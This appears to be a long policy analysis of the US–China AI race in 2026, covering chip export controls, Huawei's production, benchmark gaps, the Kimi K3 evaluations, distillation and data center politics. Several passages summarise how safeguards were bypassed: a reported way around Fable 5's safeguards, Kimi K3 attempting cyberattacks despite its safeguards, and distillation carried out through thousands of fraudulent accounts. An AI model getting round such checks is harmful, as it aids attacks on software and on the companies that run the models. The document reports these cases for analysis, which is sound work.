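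If Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch expects it to make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic case for China's memory makers, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028, but at least four times the total computing power ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies had in 2026. China could remain far behind the United States and still have enough chips for much of what American officials worry about.

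### Whether denial helps Huawei

Jensen Huang and some administration officials argue that chip restrictions give Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. Huawei spends the money on better chips, and the companies' engineers learn to use CANN. They say that if Nvidia could sell to these companies, the engineers would stay with CUDA and Huawei would lose the income and the practice. Huang has also said China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, a claim McGuire rejected in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

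Huawei has gained from Nvidia's absence. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. A smaller Chinese chipmaker, Iluvatar CoreX, doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000, according to one of Reuters' sources. Epoch gives some support to the software part of the argument. It says that Huawei's CANN software could become competitive if Chinese laboratories, pushed onto Huawei's chips by export controls, keep finding faults for Huawei to fix, but that this process has only just begun.

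Critics reply that Beijing wants its own chips whatever Washington does. China announced its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, seven years before the chip controls. Feith pointed out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. These examples show that Beijing pursues self-sufficiency without provocation, but also that it often succeeds. Feith argues that chips are different because controls deny China the tools and know-how.

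Beijing also limits how dependent its companies can become on American chips. Brookings' *Ball game's over* argues that Chinese authorities no longer trust American chip companies and would not let Chinese companies rely on them even if they wanted to. Officials have advised using the H200 to train models but preferring Chinese chips to run them, which would give Chinese laboratories the American chips they most need while keeping much of the market for Huawei. Wei Shaojun, of China's semiconductor industry association, said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

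The critics' strongest evidence is that Huawei cannot fill the orders it has. It sells everything it makes, so losing a few customers would not reduce its output, and extra demand would not increase its supply of memory. The 879,000 American chips that BIS approved by May 2026 would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's entire production for the year. Large sales would therefore add to China's supply in the short run and replace little of it.

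This argument is less convincing over ten years. Investors and officials are more willing to pay for new factories when prices are high and order books are full, even if much of the extra money now goes to memory dealers. CSIS judged in 2025 that export controls could at best slow and disrupt Huawei and SMIC's efforts to offer an alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. That would still satisfy Himes, who asked only for a longer lead.

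### Selling Chinese AI abroad

Administration officials also fear that a stronger Huawei would compete with American companies in other countries. Miller also worries that China could export chips below market price if it came close to catching up, but saw little sign of it in December 2025. By September 2026 Huawei was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times.

The packages of models, hardware and energy that Kyle Chan forecast at Brookings would go further than selling chips. According to Guancha, he said several Chinese companies already seemed to be preparing to sell more cloud computing and AI services abroad. He compared the packages to the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China finances and builds infrastructure in other countries.

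The forecast depends on China making more chips than it does now. Every Ascend chip that Huawei sells in Egypt is one that ByteDance or DeepSeek cannot buy, though Beijing might accept that shortage at home to win an early foothold. Chinese companies can already offer the models and the power, since their open-weight models are free to download and China builds power stations quickly. A foreign government might also accept a slower chip if it came with cheap financing and electricity.

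### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could test Huang's argument. If Beijing let them in and Huawei still sold every chip at the same price, production would clearly be what limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei's orders fell, and SMIC and CXMT then postponed new factories, Huang's argument would look much stronger. The tens of thousands of H200s that arrived in 2026 were too few to show either outcome. Beijing could also spoil the test by telling companies to keep buying from Huawei.

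Past investment decisions may be more informative. If restrictions drive Chinese self-sufficiency, spending on chip factories should have risen by more than Beijing's existing plans called for after the US tightened its rules in 2022, 2023 and April 2025. For software, researchers could compare Chinese laboratories that rent plenty of Nvidia chips with those that rent few. If Huang is right, the laboratories with few should do much more to improve CANN.

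The effect of American chip sales on Huawei may also change with time. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. While memory is this scarce, extra demand for Huawei's chips does little except raise their prices. If the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands as planned, Huawei will be able to make more chips to meet demand, and selling American chips to China could then take business away from it.

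## The size of the US lead and how long it could last

China's chip shortage serves Himes's purpose only if it keeps Chinese models behind American ones. It apparently did in 2026, but estimates of the US lead ranged from a couple of weeks to about eight months. Much of that variation comes from differences in how people measured the lead.

### Benchmark scores

The simplest measure of the lead is the difference between two models' scores on the same tests. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March 2026. It had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford concluded the gap had "effectively closed".

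Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, 2026) put it at around 3 percent and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure for March was lower. These series evidently measure the gap differently, so readers can follow each one over time but can't compare them with each other.

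A percentage gap also shrinks when the tests are too easy. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On three sets of mathematics problems, DeepSeek was never more than 3 points behind, because both models got nearly everything right. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers could not have trained their models on its questions. An average made up mostly of tests as easy as the mathematics ones would show the two countries almost level.

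### Months behind

The usual alternative is to find the earliest American model that did as well as a given Chinese one and count the months between them. This requires a single number for each model's ability. CAISI (2026) gets it with a method that psychologists developed for exams, which assumes that

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so the American model's odds were about 14 times as high (10<sup>460/400</sup>). On a task that the Chinese model solves one time in five, the American model would succeed nearly four times in five.

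By this measure DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The tests DeepSeek chose for its own report put it level with models about two months old. CAISI's figure is more credible because it committed to its list of tests in advance, though CAISI belongs to the department that writes the chip rules. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a smaller gap for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. Overall, the model matches an American one from six months earlier, and in cyber tasks such as breaking into software it matches one from four months earlier.

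Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in a similar way and finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more", which is consistent with these estimates.

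### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, convinced many people that the US lead was gone. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the evaluator Arena ranked it above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and cost 40 percent less. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that a lead some experts had put at three years or more in 2022 had seemingly shrunk to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up at the frontier, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

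Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The analyst scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and that none tested cyber skills, biology or pure reasoning. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

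Scaling01 then estimated the gap with two indexes. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which gives heavy weight to agents and short programming tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's index is a better guide to overall ability because it accounts for how hard each test is. The Artificial Analysis index may better reflect how useful the model is for everyday work, which is what most customers pay for.

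The British and American government testers examined only Kimi K3's cyber skills. One test in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it can already take over a small, poorly defended network.

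| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Average since 2023 | Epoch AI's index | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI's tests | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI's tests | 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index, calculated by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Epoch AI's index, calculated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

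In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the US lead was six months, and at least four. He said this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". If models improve faster, the same number of months covers a bigger difference in ability. Scaling01 says the length of the software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks almost three times as long.

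### Models that American companies have not released

All of these estimates depend on which American models the testers could use. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but restricted access to it because of its ability to find security flaws. CAISI was able to test it, and it scored 57 percent on the Chrome test. GPT-5.5, the best fully public model in the comparison, scored 41 percent, and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. The US lead on this test was therefore 36 points with Mythos Preview included, but would have been 20 points with only fully public models.

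Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement. Scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models in July because the law on releasing them was unclear, and adds that more thorough safety testing could be hiding another month of the US lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but a company trying to catch up has good reason to release its best work quickly.

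The lead may also become harder to measure. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models will not stay freely downloadable. Testers would then have to rely on whatever access the companies allowed.

Comparing a Chinese model with an earlier American one also doesn't show how long China will need to match the current American model. Scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. That is about twice the gap found by comparing with earlier models, but the projection depends on trends continuing.

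### Why fewer chips mean a delay

Suppose an American company trains a model with a new ability, and a Chinese rival has one fifth as much compute. Better methods reduce the compute needed for that ability. If the requirement falls threefold each year, the rival can match the model once it has fallen fivefold:

delay = ln 5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years, or about 18 months

The shortage delays the rival, but the rival does reach the same level. By then the American company has probably moved on to something better, and the rival has to wait again.

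The threefold rate is an assumption, and the real rate in 2026 could be quite different. The example also keeps the rival's compute fixed. If that compute grows 2.5-fold per year, as the world's compute has, the two trends combine to 7.5-fold per year and the delay falls to ln 5 ÷ ln 7.5 years, or about 10 months.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay if the rival's compute stays fixed | Delay if it grows 2.5-fold per year |
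|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 28 months | 12 months |
| Threefold | 18 months | 10 months |
| Tenfold | 8 months | 6 months |

The difference between the two delays is how much time restricting the flow of chips could add. At the threefold rate, stopping all growth in a rival's compute would add about eight months.

China has perhaps a seventh of the American total, which would put it about a year behind on the same assumptions. Measured gaps are mostly four to eight months, partly because Chinese companies concentrate their chips on a few models and copy American ones. Faster efficiency gains could also explain the difference, but to produce a six-month gap on their own, they would have to cut the compute needed for a given level of performance almost twentyfold per year.

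The same arithmetic gives some reason to doubt Himes's prediction that the lead will end. If the United States keeps five times as much compute as China, and the trends hold, China will stay about 10 months behind indefinitely. To catch up, it would have to reduce that ratio, copy faster or find methods that depend less on compute. The ratio has recently grown instead, since the American share of new compute rose in the first half of 2026.

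Scaling01's trend lines show China passing the United States in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but the lines do not meet on Epoch AI's index. The evidence from 2026 is much stronger for Himes's claim that the United States currently leads than for any particular date when that lead will end.

### Evidence from Chinese laboratories

The most direct evidence that chips affect the pace of Chinese AI comes from the companies developing it. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). KIberblick's German report *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays The Information's finding that Nvidia chips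 in other countries were decisive in developing Kimi K3. It says the next model, Kimi K4, would not appear until mid-2027 if Moonshot lost its computing power abroad.

If compute alone set Moonshot's pace, a doubled interval would mean that the company was about to lose half of its compute. That share is plausible for a company that rents heavily, though it is larger than the quarter or third of their compute that Chinese companies as a whole get from renting.

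Slower releases would widen the gap even if each new model came as close to its American competitors as Kimi K3 did. If Moonshot's models start out five months behind and American models improve steadily, a release every six months would leave Moonshot eight months behind on average, because each model ages before the next one replaces it. With a release every 12 months, the average would be 11 months. The gap between the countries would grow by less if another Chinese company released a strong model in between, but several of Moonshot's competitors also rent chips abroad.

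Z.ai's experience is less clear. It planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs). The chip restrictions could push the release from its new date at the end of the year into early 2027 or later.

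On November 23, Z.ai released the much smaller GLM-5.4 instead. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, though it has only 750 billion. If so, Chinese engineers are still finding ways to get more performance from smaller models, but Z.ai has overstated its results before. It placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

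Some press coverage in November went further than this evidence. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described a sudden crisis for Chinese developers, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote of a gap of up to nine months. Moonshot's forecast is for a complete loss of overseas computing, but the November rule still allows small data centers and case-by-case licenses. Chinese companies also have a reason to emphasize their shortage while Beijing is deciding how many H200s to let in. Even so, it would be odd for a company to say its next model might be six months late if chips made little difference.

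### What a lead is worth

Supporters usually start with security. The best American models could take control of a browser in cases where Kimi K3 could not, which suggests what a lead of a few months could mean in practice. Whoever has such a model first can use it to attack, or to find and fix flaws before others exploit them. Scaling01 argues more broadly that if models improve on their current trend for two or three more years, they will do work that takes people months or years, and the country that controls them first will have an enormous advantage.

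Delays at Chinese laboratories also give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep professional customers and develop more valuable services, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). But customers don't always want the best model, and Chinese companies gained users while they were behind. Chan testified that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

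A lead could also give developers and governments more time to work on safety. A developer that is six months ahead can spend three months testing a model and still release it first, and a government can write rules without fearing that a rival will take advantage of the pause. People who care about safety have another reason to prefer an American lead, because the testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards anyway.

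The objection is that people who are racing rarely use their lead this way. If every month ahead matters, companies have a reason to shorten their tests and governments have a reason to delay rules. Export controls add to that pressure if they convince each side that the other is trying to win outright. Chen and LaMattina reported that after Kimi K3 appeared, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned that the United States risked losing its lead. Washington was debating how to regulate AI at the time, and a warning like that makes strict rules harder to pass. But a larger lead could also ease the pressure, since a country that thinks it is about to be overtaken may cut more corners than one with a comfortable lead. Which effect is stronger depends on what governments and companies do with the time, which chip restrictions cannot determine.

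Other critics think a short lead is worth little because abilities spread so quickly. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Chen and LaMattina that open models were almost certain to match Mythos within nine months to a year. Her forecast is close to scaling01's projection of 11 months. Neaher argued that governments should spend less effort on restricting access to models and more on resilience, for example by paying for better cybersecurity and systems for fixing flaws. A year is long enough to fix a lot of software if the work starts early, so her argument is also a reason to use the lead.

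### Whether it is one race

Some Brookings scholars question the idea of a single race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress because of the limits on their industry and Beijing's priorities. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a June 2026 Brookings podcast with Chan and R. David Edelman, discusses why the two countries chose different strategies.

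Chan told the House committee that China was concentrating on efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical machines. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and "embodied AI", which includes such robots, is a major priority in China's latest five-year plan. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race for artificial general intelligence.

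If wide use matters more than being first, the lead Himes wants to keep is worth less, but chips are still important because running models across an economy takes a great deal of compute. Chan attributed China's focus on efficiency largely to its shortage of chips and money, so China may be pursuing other goals partly because the restrictions make it hard to be first. DeepSeek and Alibaba still talk about building artificial general intelligence. Chan told Congress that the United States must keep an edge in its frontier models, and that export controls had slowed China in the near term but were unlikely to stop it in the long run.

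## Other ways to preserve the lead

The United States can also protect its lead by stopping Chinese companies from copying American models, or extend it by moving faster. American companies and the US government began a crackdown on distillation in 2026, and this is the measure most likely to disprove Himes's claim that chips are the only real lever.

### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A company that owns both can train the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word. An outsider usually sees only the teacher's finished text, so it collects many answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest. American companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

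AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

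Distillation saves compute because the teacher's owner does much of the compute-intensive work. Suppose a student model solves a hard programming problem once in 50 attempts and a teacher model solves it half the time. The student's developer would need about 50 attempts to get one good example from its own model, but only about two from the teacher, and those two would run on the American company's chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation also helps because a team short of computing power can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

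Distillation does not replace the main part of training. In September 2026, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, the total would be 115 billion, less than 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. A developer that uses distillation still needs chips for the rest of the training. The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

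### The accusations against Chinese companies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

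Most of the requests concerned programming and using software tools. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, because a model learns more from the steps than from the answer alone. It had Claude score answers for reinforcement learning as well. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

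In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Moonshot had less than three weeks of access to Fable 5 before it announced Kimi K3 on July 16, because Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and withdrew it from June 12 to July 1. That might be enough time to improve the last stage of training but not to build most of Kimi K3.

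On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The six companies they accused were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Caixin Global, 2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

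China's Ministry of Commerce had already denied in the summer that Chinese companies distilled American models, and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry is right that Americans do it. Asia Times reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, trained its Inkling model partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts, though, because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model.

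People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, stopping distillation could preserve the lead at least as well as restricting chips, and Himes would be wrong to say "only".

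### The 2026 crackdown

Most efforts to prevent distillation come from American AI companies. Anthropic built programs to spot suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of accounts sending variations of the same request. It tightened checks on education, security research and startup accounts, which resellers had often exploited. It also began developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers.

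OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also set up a way to coordinate, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). But as of April the companies were sharing little because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The government could help simply by issuing guidance, as it did in 2014 for companies that exchange information about cyberattacks.

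So far the government has mostly gathered information and made threats. In an April memo, Kratsios promised to share intelligence with the companies and to "explore" ways of holding distillers accountable. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require officials to publish a list of distillers and would permit sanctions against them. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist, were "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

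The administration had avoided blacklisting DeepSeek so as not to raise tensions with Beijing, TechRadar reports. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025. Penalties would also hurt some US companies. Many use DeepSeek because it is cheap, and Just Security warns that full sanctions would raise hard questions for those that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

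The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 suggests that the companies' own safeguards had some effect by November. According to an anonymous account in The Business Times, those safeguards contributed to a delay of a month or two, and the chip rule could add about another month or two. This is a single account of one model, but it is the most direct comparison available between the two measures.

These defenses work poorly if even one good supplier is still available, as Moonshot's response shows. A person familiar with the company said the safeguards had slowed its work, so it began distilling Google's and Meta's latest models instead. Limits on chip rentals have the same weakness. Constantin adds that Moonshot, which may lose access to rented chips in Southeast Asia, has been trying harder to rent them in Europe.

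The measures also reinforce each other. Distillation is one way Chinese companies make up for having fewer chips, so blocking it makes the shortage matter more. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. This is true of training the new model, but collecting the answers it trains on takes very little of a company's own computing power, since the model being copied generates them.

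### Access to American models

The government can also forbid foreigners to use a model, as it did in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for a few trusted organizations working on cyber defense. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

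The government lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days. Officials had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the order lifted. It also trained a new safeguard that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Michael Aaron Cody argued in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that such restrictions were hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

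Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said the government wanted to prevent cyberattacks on American and allied infrastructure (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). Although the aim was not to preserve a lead over China, the episode shows that access limits can take effect within hours, and that they affect every customer if a company cannot tell who its users are.

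Open-weight Chinese models limit what such orders can achieve. Once Moonshot publishes a model, the US government cannot withdraw it, so a ban on an American model withholds only the abilities that the open model lacks. Those abilities can still matter, as Kimi K3's failure in the Chrome test showed. Keeping the strongest models from Chinese users also prevents Chinese companies from distilling them.

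But that protection lasts only until a Chinese developer reaches the same level by other means. It also costs the American company revenue that could pay for chips and research. Foreign customers who have seen a model suddenly become unavailable have a reason to choose a Chinese one that they can keep on their own computers.

### Power and data centers at home

The Brookings event was about data centers, and building more of them in the United States is another way to preserve the lead. It raises the ratio of American to Chinese compute, which the chip restrictions are meant to keep high. China has an advantage in building data centers because it adds power stations much faster, while Americans have turned against data centers.

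Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* describes how politicians in both parties responded in the summer of 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centers, the very large kind that AI companies use. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who had called his state the center of AI development, pushed to restrict data centers in rural areas and end their tax breaks. On November 3, voters opposed data centers in nearly all of the 41 local measures that CNBC counted.

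A fairly modest slowdown could cancel much of what the restrictions gain. Suppose American compute doubled each year instead of growing 2.5-fold, while Chinese compute kept growing 2.5-fold. The ratio between them would fall by a fifth each year. After three years it would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

of what it had been. Smuggling and renting provide about half of Chinese companies' compute, so stopping both completely, with no substitutes, would roughly double the ratio. Three years of slower American building would undo that.

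The size of the slowdown in this example is an assumption, and local votes may have a smaller effect. A company that loses a vote in one county can often build in another, and American companies can also build abroad and use the chips from home. But if American companies buy fewer chips, Nvidia will look for other customers. Some could be foreign data centers that rent to Chinese companies, although the November rule makes that harder.

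The Trump administration has tried to reduce the opposition with a pledge, signed by Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and others, to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their projects need. The pledge addresses complaints about electricity bills but not those about noise, water or land. New power stations and transmission lines also take years to build, while a moratorium can stop new projects immediately.

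### Adoption by businesses

American companies could also put AI to use faster. Sales would then pay for more chips and research, and higher productivity would benefit the country even if China had equally good models. In *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain* (2026), economist Diana Choyleva argues that China is already doing this. She says it can pursue frontier AI while deploying the technology widely, and that for Asia this may matter more than who has the smartest new model. In January, eight Chinese agencies issued a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation as a way to make small, cheap models.

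AI adoption does little to preserve the lead Himes described, which is in the most capable models. The benefit to American developers is indirect and takes years, and it is smaller when American businesses choose DeepSeek. Wider use also increases the need for chips.

### Research money and skilled immigrants

At a House hearing on June 30, 2026, Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said that China had overtaken the United States in total research and development spending while the administration had canceled or frozen more than 7,800 research grants (Magnier, 2026, *US must innovate faster to counter China's tech rise, lawmakers told*). She added that American scientists were leaving the country.

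Those figures cover all of science, and private companies pay for most work on frontier models. Grants matter more for training new researchers and for ideas that companies will not fund. More grant money now would probably have little effect on who has the best model in 2027, but cuts could weaken the United States for a decade.

Skilled immigration can help sooner, because an experienced researcher can contribute within months of arriving. It is also the only measure here that can both speed up the United States and slow China, if the researcher would otherwise have worked for a Chinese laboratory. Dan Wang observes that Chinese researchers come partly for the compute, which suggests that American chips also help with recruitment.

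Security officials worry that some of these researchers might take secrets home. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI secrets for two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). At another House hearing in June, David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said China uses academic collaboration, among other methods, to acquire technology. John Yang, the leader of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, replied that the government should use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer", according to Magnier's *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (2026). American laboratories could lose many researchers if the government imposed broad restrictions on people of Chinese descent to stop a few thieves.

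### Allies and Pax Silica

Helberg also leads Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep China out of the supply chains for AI. By July 2026, 22 other countries and the European Union had signed up. Allies matter because the United States doesn't directly control Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory or data centers in Southeast Asia.

Allies can contribute mostly by making chip restrictions work better. They can also help against distillation, since some resellers operate outside China. In April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

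Allies may hesitate to give up Chinese customers if US policy keeps changing, because a Dutch or Taiwanese company planning a factory can't know which policy will last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that Trump scrapped the Biden administration's rule on worldwide chip exports in May 2025 and later allowed H200 sales, while Congress pushed for tighter controls.

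### The case against relying on chips

Chatham House, a British policy institute, also disputes that chips are a lasting bottleneck. It argued in April 2026 that export controls on their own would largely fail to slow Chinese AI or buy the United States time. One reason is that demand for AI makes smuggling so profitable that it grows faster than the government's ability to stop it. Brokers have similarly kept the spyware trade going despite regional export controls.

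Chatham House thinks that progress depends less and less on raw computing power. Developers can also improve a model's design, its algorithms and the way it runs. DeepSeek released a strong model at a much lower price than its American competitors, and Huawei produced an advanced phone in 2023 despite US controls. Chatham House concludes that people will get around any single point of control. It also thinks that the race now depends partly on who gets AI into use fastest, and that smaller models on ordinary chips are often sufficient for this.

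One proposal would keep export controls and add limits on the compute available for training, restrictions on what users can ask powerful models and how often, and identity checks on cloud customers. A country would find it much harder to get around all of these at once, provided allies applied them together.

Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, welcomed the decision to allow H200 sales and drew a similar conclusion from it. In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, he distinguishes between training a model and deploying it in factories, government offices and the military. Deployment can use weaker chips if there are enough of them. Hsu therefore thinks China's main constraints are now electricity, data centers, cooling, networks and the ability to fit AI into real organizations. He describes withholding a particular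 chip as "more like a speed bump than a roadblock".

Hsu adds that Chinese companies have learned from repeated changes in US policy not to depend on American chips. He would focus controls on very large computing clusters and on military, surveillance and intelligence uses, and set standards for using Chinese models in sensitive American settings.

### The reply

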